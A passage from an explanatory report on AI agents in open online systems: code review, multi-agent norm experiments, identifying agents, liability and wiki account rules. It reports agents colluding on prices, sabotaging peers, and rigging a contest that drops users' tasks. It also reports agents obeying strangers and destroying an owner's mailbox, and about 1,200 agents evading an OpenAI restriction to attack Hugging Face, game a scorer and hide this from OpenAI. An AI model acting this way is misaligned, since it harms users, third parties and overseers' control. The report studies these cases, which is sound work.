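Maintainers have also been checking agents' work more. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the share of agents' proposals merged without review fell from over 50 per cent in mid-2025 to about 12 per cent in February 2026, close to the 14 per cent for people. Projects were more willing to skip review when an agent had only added tests than when it had fixed a bug. But among 22,000 developers at customers of the analytics company Faros AI, the number of changes merged without review was 31 per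 cent higher when their organisations used AI most than when they used it least, and the typical review took more than five times as long. Both results are what one would expect when reviewers can't keep up, though the figures combine people's and agents' work, and other things may have changed between the periods.

Better code also wouldn't prevent some of the most common rejections. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) examined over 33,000 proposals and found that duplicates, failed builds and unwanted features explained most rejections among those that maintainers actively reviewed. Better agents should cause fewer failed builds, but if 50 of them fix the same bug, the project still has to reject 49 of the fixes. Maintainers also have reason to reject a feature they don't want, even if the code is flawless. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), based on 717 manually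 reviewed proposals, likewise warns that a rejection may reflect how a project works rather than a fault in the agent's code.

Good submissions can take more work than bad ones. For each genuine vulnerability, curl's team has to write or correct a fix, find out when the flaw first appeared, publish an advisory and deal with the person who reported it. Suppose a false report takes one hour and a genuine one ten. At the rates of early 2025, the team would need about 3 hours a week. At the rates of spring 2026, it would need about 17, or 70 if all seven weekly reports were genuine.

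Those 70 hours would at least make curl safer, and AI could take over some of them. Some of the scanner's suggested fixes were almost exactly right, though more often a person had to work through a long report and write the fix. The supply of old bugs may also run out. Stenberg mentions a suggestion that discoveries will level off within a few years, as they did with fuzzing, an older technique that feeds programs random input. People can always think of more new features, so those won't run out in the same way.

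Even for bugs, the limit depends on what a project considers worth fixing. Stenberg complains that AI models keep finding combinations of curl's options that no real user would try. By November 2026, the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, as many as the reward programme had found in six years. Its maintainers now treat the least plausible flaws as ordinary bugs, but they still have to decide how unlikely a flaw must be to no longer count as a security problem.

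## Can agents build norms of their own?

People wrote almost all the rules described so far, and people enforce them. If agents that share a system could police one another, as the regulars of an early wiki did, the owner of a small site would have far less to do. The agents would have to behave alike and also notice and respond when one of them breaks a norm. A norm that protects only the agents would be of little use to the site's owner.

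### Five agents and a lake

Researchers have mostly studied this with shared resources, much like the fisheries behind Ostrom's principles. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of a language model live off one resource. In one version, the resource is a lake with up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately decide how much to catch, then see what everyone took and can talk about it. The remaining stock doubles, up to 100 tons, but the fishery collapses if fewer than 5 tons are left.

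If each agent catches 10 tons a month, 50 remain and grow back to 100, so the group can fish indefinitely. If each catches 12 tons, 20 per cent more, the lake holds 80 tons in the second month and 40 in the third. The agents want 60 tons a month, so they empty the lake in the third month.

A group passed if its resource lasted 12 months. GPT-4o, the best of the 15 models tested, passed 8 of 15 runs, and most models passed none. Many ruined the resource in the first month, before the agents could talk. Talking reduced overuse by 21 per cent.

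The researchers also gave four GPT-4o agents three months to settle into a routine, then added a fifth with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore everyone else's welfare. The pass rate fell from 53 to 33 per cent, and the average agent's total catch nearly halved. In one successful run, the newcomer took a large catch at first and the others persuaded it to take less. That group had formed a norm that survived a breach, but more often groups failed to withstand a single selfish member.

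These models are now old. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir et al., 2025) repeated the test and found that GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo and the newer DeepSeek-V3 preserved the lake in every run, while GPT-4o-mini emptied it in the first month every time. GPT-4o's perfect score doesn't mean that it had improved, because the repeat used only a few runs per model and only the lake, which had been the easiest of GovSim's three versions.

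Its most useful result comes from mixed groups. When one GPT-4o-mini agent joined four DeepSeek-V3 agents, it overfished at first, then cut its catch after the others objected, and the group passed every run. With two GPT-4o-mini agents, the group passed one run in three. With three, it never passed, because the lake was empty before anyone could object. The DeepSeek-V3 agents could persuade newcomers to follow their norm, but only when there were few enough newcomers for the lake to survive their first month. The result also depended on which model was in the majority, since four GPT-4-turbo agents with one GPT-4o-mini agent always failed within a few months.

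GPT-4o-mini could also pass every run without better agents in its group if the researchers added one sentence. The sentence stated how much the group could safely take and warned that the stock would shrink if everyone took more. The owner of a real system could publish such a limit, which would be simpler than waiting for agents to work it out.

Agents can hardly form a norm for sharing a resource if they can't see how much the others take. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested this situation with four copies of a model that drew electricity from a shared reserve without communicating or seeing one another's withdrawals. GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 all preserved the reserve when it could refill as fast as they needed. When their needs exceeded its maximum refill rate by 20 per cent, all three drew it down and later had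 less electricity themselves. The researchers calculated that even purely self-interested users would have preserved the reserve if they had given enough weight to later rounds. Many open systems resemble this one, because a visitor to a public API can't see how much everyone else is requesting.

### Letting agents make the laws

Discussion is a weak form of government, so later experiments gave agents stronger ones. Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, had agents elect a leader each round from candidates with competing plans. Elected leadership increased survival time by 129 per cent. The leader could not force anyone to catch less, but saw each agent's true catch and reported on it to the group. People designed the elections and wrote the candidates' characters, so the experiment shows that agents can use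 such an institution but does not show that they would invent one.

Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, let agents write laws as short computer programs. Five agents shared a lake for 12 rounds, and each needed 7 units of fish a round to stay alive. After each catch they could propose laws, such as a limit on catches, and vote on them. The simulation enforced every law that passed. When fish were plentiful, nobody starved in 75 per cent of runs with laws, compared with 52.5 per cent without, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for the study's six comparisons (p = 0.21). Results varied widely between models.

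| Model | Runs without starvation, no laws | Runs without starvation, with laws |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Some groups failed for reasons other than greed. Without laws, groups of Mistral Large 3 never overfished, but on average more than three of their five members starved. When the lake could no longer feed five agents, laws made almost no difference, and only one group in 40 avoided starvation. A starting reserve of 100 units, which the agents could vote to share out, raised that number to 11 in 40.

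Proposals to expel an agent, the harshest penalty a community has, passed less than 2 per cent of the time if the ballot showed who would go, while limits on catches passed 35 per cent of the time. Rehm then presented one removal law to voters in different ways. It passed 8 per cent of the time when it named the agent to be removed at once, and 55 per cent when the removal would happen later and the ballot named nobody. Most voters in the second case mentioned the removal when they explained their vote, so they had not overlooked it.

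Nobody in that replay had broken a rule, so the agents' reluctance to expel a peer was reasonable, and it doesn't show that they would keep one that cheated. Their sensitivity to wording is more worrying. When food was scarce, 91 per cent of agents accepted their own removal after reading a sentence about duty to the community, compared with 2.5 per cent after a sentence about self-interest. On an open system, every operator writes its own instructions, which other participants cannot see. A norm that held among agents with one set of instructions might fail when agents with different instructions join.

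### Peers with no one in charge

Sharing a lake is a simple case because everyone wants the same thing from it. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes messier tests, in which agents worked as equals on shared projects. All the agents ran on Claude models, so the results can't show how agents from different companies would treat one another.

In one test, groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a computer game together. The older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, opened hundreds of pull requests in the largest groups but merged few of them, because the changes often conflicted and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts by mostly keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 both shared files and merged most of its changes. Assigning teams or putting one agent in charge made little difference. Staying out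 of one another's files is a norm that works when a project has plenty of files, but it doesn't help agents that all want the same thing, such as a particular restaurant table.

In another test, which came closer to that problem, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. Anthropic suggests that a shared forum might let agents agree on better practice, depending on their instructions and the model.

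Agents readily agreed on prices when doing so was profitable. Between three and eight agents sold products that cost them all the same, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they had no direct channel, they watched the public price list and matched one another's prices to the penny. This has the main features of a norm, since each seller could see the others' prices and would notice if one dropped. However, it came at the expense of the customers, who had no say in it.

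Anthropic also gave three agents incompatible tasks. Each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none knew about the other two. With every model, the agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and sabotaged one another's work. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent shutting the others out or never settled. With the newer Mythos 5, 98 per cent of 120 runs ended in a truce, though sometimes only after one agent had used force.

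In many of the truces, the agents explained their conflicting instructions, cleaned up the damage and asked for a person to step in, which is about the best one could hope for when instructions are incompatible. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents instead held a contest to decide which programming language performed best. The agent assigned to Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and the losers accepted the result. This ended the fight, but the losing agents had given up the tasks their users set. Agents can therefore reach a settlement that suits their working relationship better than it suits their users.

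### Whom do agents obey?

Outside such tests, agents also deal with people who did not set them up. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied this in a laboratory with six agents running on OpenClaw, four using the model Kimi K2.5 and two using Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual computer and email account and joined group chats on Discord, a messaging service. Twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents for a reported two weeks, though the paper's timeline runs from 2 to 22 February 2026. The researchers were free to try to break the agents, and most of what the agents did began with a request from a person.

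The agents often trusted the wrong people. Some followed instructions from researchers who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information, or fell for someone posing as an owner. Unsafe practices also spread from one agent to another. In one case, a researcher asked somebody else's agent, Ash, to keep a secret and then to delete the email containing it. Ash had no tool for deleting an email. After the researcher kept pressing, Ash asked the researcher, instead of its owner, for confirmation and then reset its whole email set-up. It lost access to its mail and didn't properly check that the secret was gone.

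Ash was, in effect, extending default trust to anyone who wrote to it. A person in a similar job would normally know that a visitor can't authorise destroying the employer's mailbox, because everyone in an office shares that norm. The agents also needed help with much simpler conventions. When the researchers told one to check its email and respond when appropriate, it kept answering the same messages, and they had to revise its instructions over several days before it stopped.

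Shapira and colleagues also list five cases in which attempted misuse failed. Agents refused to help forge the sender of an email, resisted a researcher's manipulation, and recognised policy violations in a message broadcast to them. In another case, agents coordinated over a suspicious request. This case comes closest to a norm because they warned a peer instead of each judging the request alone.

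The eleven failures and five successes can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because the researchers were looking for weaknesses and needed only one example to prove each. They also ignored OpenClaw's security advice not to give untrusted people direct access to an agent's chat. But even if an owner follows that advice, any agent that reads email or public web pages has to deal with text from strangers.

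### Warnings and webs of trust

On Moltbook, the social network for agents, such communities could form without researchers designing them. Chen, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Learn from Each Other*, followed it and several similar sites for a month. They counted 167,963 registered agents, 23,980 posts and 232,813 comments, so at most one agent in seven had written a post. Moltbook later passed 2.8 million registered agents, but Chen and colleagues warn that this count probably includes inactive and bulk-registered accounts. The earlier figure of 88 agents per person therefore reflects how easy it was to register more than how many agents took part.

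It is also hard to know whether agents or people wrote the posts. Security researchers showed that people could post as agents through Moltbook's early API, and some widely shared posts came from accounts that people ran to advertise their own products. The site also carried promotion for a cryptocurrency. The study did not measure what share of posts was spam, so it can't show whether members kept spam under control.

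It does describe members protecting one another. One agent discovered that an add-on presented as a weather tool was stealing login details, and within 24 hours others had built tools to check add-ons. When another agent published its operator's private information in retaliation, members condemned this as "digital arson" and proposed ways to keep such secrets separate. These reactions look very much like norms, because members noticed breaches and responded without anyone in authority telling them to.

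The evidence for such norms is thin, though. Chen and colleagues ran their own agents on these sites, and one person classified the posts. An operator may have asked an agent to look for malicious add-ons or to write the checking tool. Most importantly, the tool protects only those who use it, and the study gives no count of agents that checked their add-ons after it was published.

Agents may also fail to act on a good warning. In another of Anthropic's tests, groups of four agents chose between two options. The facts they all knew pointed to the wrong option, while each fact favouring the right one was known to only one agent. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, but groups of the other models did so only 17 to 36 per cent of the time. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. An agent that alone has spotted a malicious add-on is in much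 the same position as a group member with a decisive fact the others lack.

Agents also lose the reputation they built on a site when the site disappears, unless they can take that reputation with them. Chen and colleagues report that more than 130 sites for agents appeared within weeks and that at least 40 per cent soon stopped working.

The most elaborate attempt at portable trust comes from OpenLife, a project that kept six agents running on the open internet for about 12 weeks in spring 2026. Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) report in *OpenLife* that one agent, liv, used a key from a stranger's email before checking who had sent it. The agents then began recording how much they trusted each contact. When one exposed a fraudulent marketplace for small jobs, the others received a warning, so they did not have to discover the fraud themselves.

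The agents also wanted to tell a real autonomous agent from a person typing prompts into a model. They settled on three kinds of proof:

- a credential that the agent obtained by getting through a login system by itself
- an unbroken record of running on its own budget
- signatures from established agents that recognised it as the same agent over time

Each agent endorses another by signing a hash of the other's memory. The hash changes if the memory does, so each endorsement applies to only one version of the memory. These endorsements form a web of trust. If a newcomer has signatures from agents that a member already trusts, the member has some reason to trust the newcomer too.

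A signature shows that a peer vouched for an agent, but not that the peer judged well. Anyone who controls enough established agents can also get others admitted, which is the weakness Douceur found in vouching. An experiment with six agents run by one research team could hardly test this, and Masumori and colleagues don't report letting an impostor try to join.

People strongly influenced what these agents did. Masumori and colleagues removed OpenClaw's default instruction not to pursue self-preservation and told the agents they were "artificial life, living in the real world". They also created accounts, fixed faults, made changes the agents requested, and eventually paid each agent's running costs of up to $15 a day. The researchers acknowledge that they can't cleanly separate what emerged by itself from the effects of the new instructions. The agents may well have worked out the details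 of the web of trust, but people had given them the goal of staying alive, which made proof of their continued existence useful to them.

One episode in the same account is more encouraging for site owners. The agents at first posted in bulk, got few replies, and once had their work dismissed as "slop". They then wrote less and tried to build relationships. People had enforced a norm on the agents in the usual way, by ignoring or criticising them. This may have worked because each agent had a lasting name, remembered the response and had a limited budget for posting. An agent that exists for a single task has none of these reasons to change.

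### Norms against outsiders

During a test in July 2026, agents got past a restriction that OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), staff of the research groups METR and Redwood Research, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of the agents shared an unsanctioned message board and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents developed norms for working together, such as vetoes and calls to stop, but none of them alerted OpenAI, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*.

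At least one of those vetoes held: Axios reports that an agent dropped its plan to email a real person because another agent objected. So agents can set limits for one another and keep to them, even in a group of hundreds. But Hugging Face was not represented on the board, and those limits did not stop the attack. The agents on DSEWiki had likewise helped one another to the detriment of the wiki's moderator.

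These agents ran on a few models from one company. Their tasks differed, but many were impossible, and the agents all aimed to trick the same automated scorer into passing them, so they had unusually strong reasons to cooperate. Agents with different operators might find it harder to organise an attack, but also harder to agree on rules that would protect a site. If 50 agents arrive at a site and take turns, its owner can't tell from the outside whether they are following a norm that protects the site or one that only keeps them out of one another's way while they use up its capacity.

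## Can a system know whose agent it is dealing with?

A site owner may want to know four things about a visitor: whether it is an agent, which operator runs it, who it is acting for, and how it has behaved before. Each needs its own evidence. For example, the owner can be certain that a request comes from Meta's Muse without knowing which user asked for it or whether that user missed the last three appointments.

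### Is it an agent?

The simplest method is for the operator to identify its agent in the User-Agent label attached to each request. But a missing declaration doesn't show that the visitor is a person. Reid and colleagues point out that even if a business offers separate entrances for people and agents, an undeclared agent can use the one for people.

Payment networks can identify an agent's owner more reliably, because they already know the cardholder. Mastercard's Agent Pay, launched in Australia in January 2026, lets holders of certain cards authorise an agent to buy things. According to Reid and colleagues, the shop, the shop's bank and the bank that issued the card can each recognise that an agent made the purchase. This helps shops, but not sites such as wikis, where editing doesn't involve a card payment.

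### Which operator runs it?

The most developed answer is Web Bot Auth, a method for signing web requests that a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) is turning into a standard. It does for agents roughly what DKIM does for email. The current draft, by Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, works as follows:

1. The operator creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a fixed address on its own website.
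2. The agent uses the private key to sign each request. It attaches the signature, the address of the public key, and a note listing what it signed, when the signature expires and which key it used.
3. The receiving website fetches the public key from that address, unless it has a recent copy, and checks the signature.
4. If the signature is valid, the website can treat the address as the visitor's name and log it, limit it or block it.

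The website has to store the address each key came from. Suppose it has already saved a fraudster's key from the fraudster's own address. The fraudster then signs a request with that key but gives Google's address. If the website looks up only the key, it will accept the signature and record the visit as Google's, and Google will have no way of noticing.

The draft requires the agent to sign little more than the receiving website's name and the address of its own key. Anyone who obtains a copy of such a request could therefore reuse the signature on the same website until it expires, even with different contents. An agent that books appointments should also sign the contents, so that nobody can change the time. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures last no more than 24 hours. The internet company Cloudflare, which checks signatures for its customers' websites, recommends about one minute,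 according to the explainer *web-bot-auth*.

Verified addresses are better for a website to count than accounts or IP addresses. If an operator's 1,200 agents all sign with keys from one address, a single rate limit can cover them. The draft ignores anything after a question mark in the address, because an operator could otherwise create endless variations. But it treats each subdomain as a separate name, so a website would have to group subdomains itself, as Google does for bulk email.

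The working group had planned to submit finished specifications for the standard by 30 April 2026, but it approved its first official draft only on 1 September, according to the draft's history page, IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026). Some operators and websites already use the method, though it is not final. A companion proposal, IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), would let operators publish a description of each agent, including its purpose and how often it expects to send requests. A website could then notice when an agent listed at ten requests an hour sends 200.

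Few agents seem to identify themselves this way. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer and colleagues (2026), examined 30 prominent agents and found that 21 had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI. It found only one, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, that signed its requests. The index predates Muse and Dots, and it counts products, so it can't show what share of agents' visits carry a signature. Cloudflare's *AI Insights* tracks the adoption of agent standards across 200,000 popular domains, but that measures how ready websites are, not how often agents sign their requests.

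### For whom is it acting?

A signature from the company behind a personal agent doesn't show that any customer asked the agent to make the request. Meunier and Major deliberately leave delegation out of their draft. In their example, Alice's agent uses a browser on another company's computer. The agent and the browser can both sign the request, and the website can verify both signatures, but this doesn't prove that the agent authorised the browser to act for it.

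South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a credential that shows whose agent a system is dealing with. It extends the standards that already let people log in to one service with an account from another. The scheme uses three signed records. One identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and the third, the delegation, links the two and states what the agent may do and until when. For example, a user might allow her agent to book one dental appointment before Friday for no more than £60. The dentist's system would check the signatures, the date and the limits, and refuse a request for two appointments.

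A valid credential can still be out of date. Reid and colleagues imagine a company that mistakenly authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000, then corrects the limit to $10,000. But the agent checked its authority only when the negotiation began, several days earlier, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. Checking again just before the purchase would prevent this. A cooling-off period would also help, though the other party, such as a seller or a dentist, would have to wait before relying on the deal.

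Websites don't always need to know who the user is. Cloudflare has introduced a Hashed User ID, and *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) describes it as a way to act against one account behind a shared agent. If one Muse user in a thousand keeps missing appointments, a dentist could refuse that user and still accept the other 999. This is clearly better than blocking the whole operator. How well it protects privacy depends on whether different websites receive different identifiers for the same person, because websites that receive the same identifier could compare their records.

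It also doesn't stop one person from opening several accounts with the operator. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to prevent this without revealing anyone's name. An issuer, such as a government, checks that an applicant is a real person who doesn't already have one of its credentials. The person's device then uses the credential to create a different pseudonym for each website, along with a mathematical proof that the pseudonym is backed by a valid credential, without revealing which one. The person keeps the same pseudonym when returning to a website, but two websites cannot match their pseudonyms, even with the issuer's help. Friedman and Resnick suggested much the same arrangement in 2001.

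If each entry in a restaurant's lottery for 20 tables required a personhood credential, the ten people who had entered under five names each would have one entry each, and all 100 people would again have a 20 per cent chance. But people can lend or sell their credentials, and if there are several issuers, someone may get a credential from each. A personhood credential also shows only that a person stands behind a request, not that a person made it. Ana's agent could present her credential, and for a booking system that may be what everyone wants.

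### How has it behaved before?

Once a website can recognise an operator, it can keep a record of that operator's conduct. If websites shared these records, they would not each have to discover bad operators for themselves. One website might report that 30 of an operator's 100 bookings ended in no-shows, and others could look up the operator's verified address before accepting a booking. Web Bot Auth provides the address but no way for websites to share such reports. Cloudflare is well placed to provide one because it sees traffic to many websites. In August 2026, its *Everything we launched during Agents Week* described basing the company's defences on "continuous trust" ratings for people and bots alike.

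Shared ratings are easy to manipulate if identities are easy to create. Reid and colleagues describe an agent that registers three identities and uses them to praise a fourth. The remedy is to trace all four to one operator and ignore the praise. Honest ratings can mislead too, because language models that summarise reports about other agents tend to give praise more weight than criticism. A rating system would therefore have to reward people for reporting bad experiences. Reid and colleagues found no system in use that both resisted false identities and corrected this bias. An operator with a good rating also attracts more business and so collects more ratings, whether or not its agents remain the best.

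A deposit gives operators a reason to behave well even when nobody knows their history. The operator puts down money with each booking and gets it back if the customer turns up or cancels in time. Suppose an operator gains £6 by holding a slot it may never use, and the dentist recognises three in ten such bookings as abuse. The expected penalty is 0.3 times the deposit, so the deposit must be at least £20 to cancel out the gain. If the dentist also wrongly keeps the deposit of one honest patient in a hundred, honest patients lose 20p each on average.

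The operator gains nothing by splitting the bookings among many accounts, because 500 slots still require £10,000 in deposits. Honest newcomers get their money back, which they wouldn't with an entry fee for each new name. They still need £20 to spare, though, and someone has to decide what counts as abuse. If the dentist decides and keeps the money, patients may reasonably suspect that they will lose their deposit if their bus is late. Deposits suit bookings much better than looking up information, since handling a deposit for each weather forecast would cost far more than the forecast.

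### One dental appointment

Suppose Ana asks her agent to book her dentist's ten o'clock slot on Tuesday, and the dentist's calendar software uses all of these checks. The agent signs its request and attaches a £20 deposit, Ana's delegation and a pseudonym from her personhood credential. The software verifies each of these, looks up the operator's record and confirms the appointment.

| Check | What the dentist learns | What the dentist still doesn't know |
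|---|---|---|
| Signed request | It was signed with a key that the operator publishes | Whether the operator is honest, or whether somebody stole the key |
| Delegation | Ana let this agent book one appointment before Friday | Whether the agent understood which time she wanted |
| Personhood credential | Nobody has used the same credential for another booking here | Whether Ana lent it to somebody |
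| Shared record | How often this operator's bookings ended in no-shows | How Ana will behave, or how the operator's newest model will |
| Deposit | Somebody will lose £20 if she doesn't turn up | Whether £20 matters to that person |

A dentist needs a patient's name anyway, so the pseudonym adds little privacy. It would be more useful at a restaurant, which may need to know only that the same person hasn't reserved five tables. The checks don't create more appointments or tables, so if the agents of 40 patients all pass and ask for ten o'clock, the dentist still has to choose one patient.

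### What Wikimedia asked for

In October 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation asked for website owners to be able to identify agents and choose how to deal with them, a much more modest proposal than this scheme. It had already set out related aims for bots, including documenting where its traffic comes from and being able to enforce different levels of access.

Identification and choice both matter, because a label is of little use to an owner who can only admit every agent or none. Web Bot Auth would meet much of the request if AI companies signed all their agents' traffic automatically. An operator could then sign an edit without knowing that its agent was making one. With such signatures, the moderator of DSEWiki, the German programming wiki, might have known whom to contact in May, but not if the agents had reached the wiki by a route that bypassed the signing.

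In an August 2026 report for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues describe what else operators and others could do in "open environments", where agents meet strangers and nobody is in charge. They start from the reverse of default trust, advising organisations to assume that any unknown agent may be hostile, however cooperative it seems at first. Organisations can restrict their own agents to narrow tasks in which little can go wrong, or let them act more freely and rely on voluntary standards to establish trust. The main controls depend on different people taking action.

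| Control | Who has to act | What it could do for an open system |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limits on an agent's actions and spending | Its operator | Contain a runaway agent before it floods a site |
| Labels and signatures on requests | Its operator | Show the owner whom to contact |
| Warnings to others about incidents | Operators, by agreement | Let sites prepare for a problem seen elsewhere |
| One basic credential per person, with each agent tied to a person | A trusted issuer | Expose one party posing as many |
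| Statistical detection of linked accounts | Whoever runs the shared service | Find false identities that got past other checks |

Hard limits are probably the most useful of these in the short run, because an operator can introduce them without waiting for anyone else. A limit of 100 edits a day across all its agents would have greatly reduced the flood on DSEWiki, if the agents could not get around it. The report doesn't measure how well the controls work, though, and it is difficult to set a limit that stops a runaway agent without interrupting useful work.

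The shared controls need institutions that don't exist yet. Technical standards for agents' credentials are mature, according to Reid and colleagues, but no widely trusted body issues the credentials. They compare this gap to the one Let's Encrypt filled for websites by issuing free certificates automatically, which helped make encrypted connections nearly universal. A commercial platform can issue credentials to its own agents but has no incentive to issue them to agents that people run on their own computers.

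### Is identification worth the trouble?

A known operator can still do harm. Meunier and Major say that a valid signature doesn't show whether an agent is benign, or even who operates it. Knowing the operator's address mainly helps after something has gone wrong, because the system's owner can complain, restrict all of that operator's agents or warn others. The flood on DSEWiki suggests how useful those options can be.

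Keys can also be stolen, and Web Bot Auth has no way to cancel a stolen key immediately. The operator can remove it from the published list, but each website keeps accepting it until its saved copy of the list expires, which takes up to a day in the draft's example. Shorter storage times would limit the damage but require more frequent checks. Delegation credentials have a similar problem. Current systems deal with it by making credentials expire quickly, but an agent that works for months then has to keep renewing them.

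The most serious difficulty is that dishonest operators don't have to sign anything. An operator can also switch to another address when one is blocked, and Meunier and Major don't try to prevent this, because their method "targets honest clients that want to be recognised". Signing can still help owners if they reward it, for example by giving signed requests a larger allowance, as Wikimedia's APIs do for programs that log in. The allowance for unsigned requests then has to be small enough to contain abuse but large enough for ordinary readers, whose browsers don't sign anything either. Even then, operators could spread unsigned requests over many internet addresses. Owners therefore still need limits on total load, although identification makes honest agents easier to manage and leaves owners more time to deal with the rest.

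Whoever decides which signatures count gains power over who can use the web. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* objects that an operator must apply to Cloudflare for its approved list, meet its policies and send enough traffic. Cloudflare also removes inactive operators, so an agent that checks a few archives once a month could find it hard to qualify, even though site owners would hardly notice its visits. The signing method doesn't require such a list, since any website can fetch an operator's key and decide for itself. But a volunteer with a small wiki will probably leave that decision to a company like Cloudflare. Free, automatic certificates and a choice of issuers would reduce the gatekeepers' power, though each additional issuer of personhood credentials makes it easier for one person to get several credentials.

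Anonymous users have the most to lose. Meunier and Major warn that a key tied to one person makes that person easier to track, and suggest that keys represent a company or a role instead. This works for Muse's users, who share an operator with millions of others. But when someone runs an agent at home, a key used only by that agent effectively identifies its owner. Personhood credentials could let such a person prove something useful without giving a name, and so could deposits if the system accepts anonymous payments. But a website that asks every visitor for a credential excludes people who can't get one or don't trust the issuer. It makes sense to ask only for the information a task requires, which for reading a page is usually none.

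### Who pays for the damage?

Operators would have a stronger reason to control their agents if they had to pay for the harm the agents cause. In the paper that Rijo describes, published on 5 November 2026, Cloudflare argues that websites now bear most of the cost when agents cause problems, such as disputed purchases. It proposes that everyone's responsibilities stay the same when an agent comes between a user and a website, and that websites be able to hold both the user and the operator accountable. A new coalition is to take the work to standards bodies, but a technical standard can't make anyone legally liable. Cloudflare sells tools for managing agents and has not named the coalition's members, so it is hard to judge how much support the principle has.

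Lawmakers have so far taken smaller steps. Under California's AB 316, in effect since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm cannot use the defense that the AI acted autonomously. This removes an obvious excuse for an operator surprised by its agent, but the injured party still has to prove the rest of the case, including that the system caused the harm.

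The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025. The directive would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to prove fault. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes its manufacturer liable for defects without proof of fault. It could apply to the company that supplies a personal agent. But it compensates individuals only for injury, damaged property and lost data, so it would not cover the evenings a moderator spends deleting pages.

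Responsibility is harder to divide when a user sets the task, one company supplies the agent and another supplies the model. Reid and colleagues suggest that organisations that share a system each sign a record of what their own agents did. The signature commits the organisation to that version, which would help a court or an insurer, though it doesn't prove that the record is true. This wouldn't cover strangers on an open wiki, who haven't agreed to sign such records.

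Even a clear right to compensation would rarely help the owner of a small site. If clearing up after an agent takes four hours and the owner values an hour at £20, the claim is worth £80, less than a lawyer would charge to review it. A forfeited deposit could settle a claim of that size, but a wiki's owner would have to collect the deposit before accepting the edit.

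## What is lost when open systems close?

An account is the least a wiki's owner can require before accepting an edit. *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts* (Hill and Shaw, 2020) studied 136 wikis and found that the requirement reduced vandalism but also lost the wikis a large share of their good edits. Owners may not expect that loss, because signing up is usually free and quick.

### What happened on 136 wikis

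The wikis belonged to Wikia, a company now called Fandom that hosts volunteer-written sites about games, television and other subjects. Each had let visitors edit without an account until its administrators began requiring one. In 2012 Wikia's staff gave Hill and Shaw a list of 181 wikis that had made this change. Hill and Shaw studied the 136 that were active enough and had received edits from visitors without accounts before the change but almost none after it.

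Hill and Shaw fitted a trend to each wiki's activity over the eight weeks on either side of the change and measured the jump at the change. Comparing simple averages from before and after could mislead, because a wiki about a television series may be growing or shrinking anyway. Hill and Shaw counted an edit as low quality if another user later undid it completely.

| Per week on a typical wiki | Just before | Just after | Change |
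|---|---|---|---|
| Edits that somebody later undid | 44 | 10 | 77% fewer |
| Edits that nobody undid | 617 | 409 | 34% fewer |
| Accounts making their first edit | 6.6 | 8.1 | 22% more |

A typical wiki avoided 34 bad edits a week but lost 208 good ones, about six for each bad edit avoided. A second measure, which gives more weight to text that survives later edits, fell by 44 per cent, so the wikis lost more than small corrections. The rise in new editors is less certain, because it shrinks and is no longer statistically significant when the largest wikis are excluded.

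People who already had accounts also made about 37 per cent fewer lasting edits, although the new rule required nothing more of them. Hill and Shaw's explanation is that strangers' edits, even poor ones, prompt regulars to do more. For example, a visitor might add a clumsy sentence about a character in a game, and a regular might come to fix it and then write two more paragraphs.

The study had no comparison group of similar wikis that stayed open. Administrators chose when to act, and if some acted when vandalism was at its peak, part of the drop in bad edits would have happened anyway. The effects also varied, and lasting edits rose on 50 of the wikis. But *Research:Value of IP Editing*, a Wikimedia research page, describes an experiment with a similar result. Merely asking people to register before they edited cut overall productivity by 25 per cent. Making it clearer that they could continue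 without an account reduced the loss to 15 per cent.

### Newcomers who did not stay

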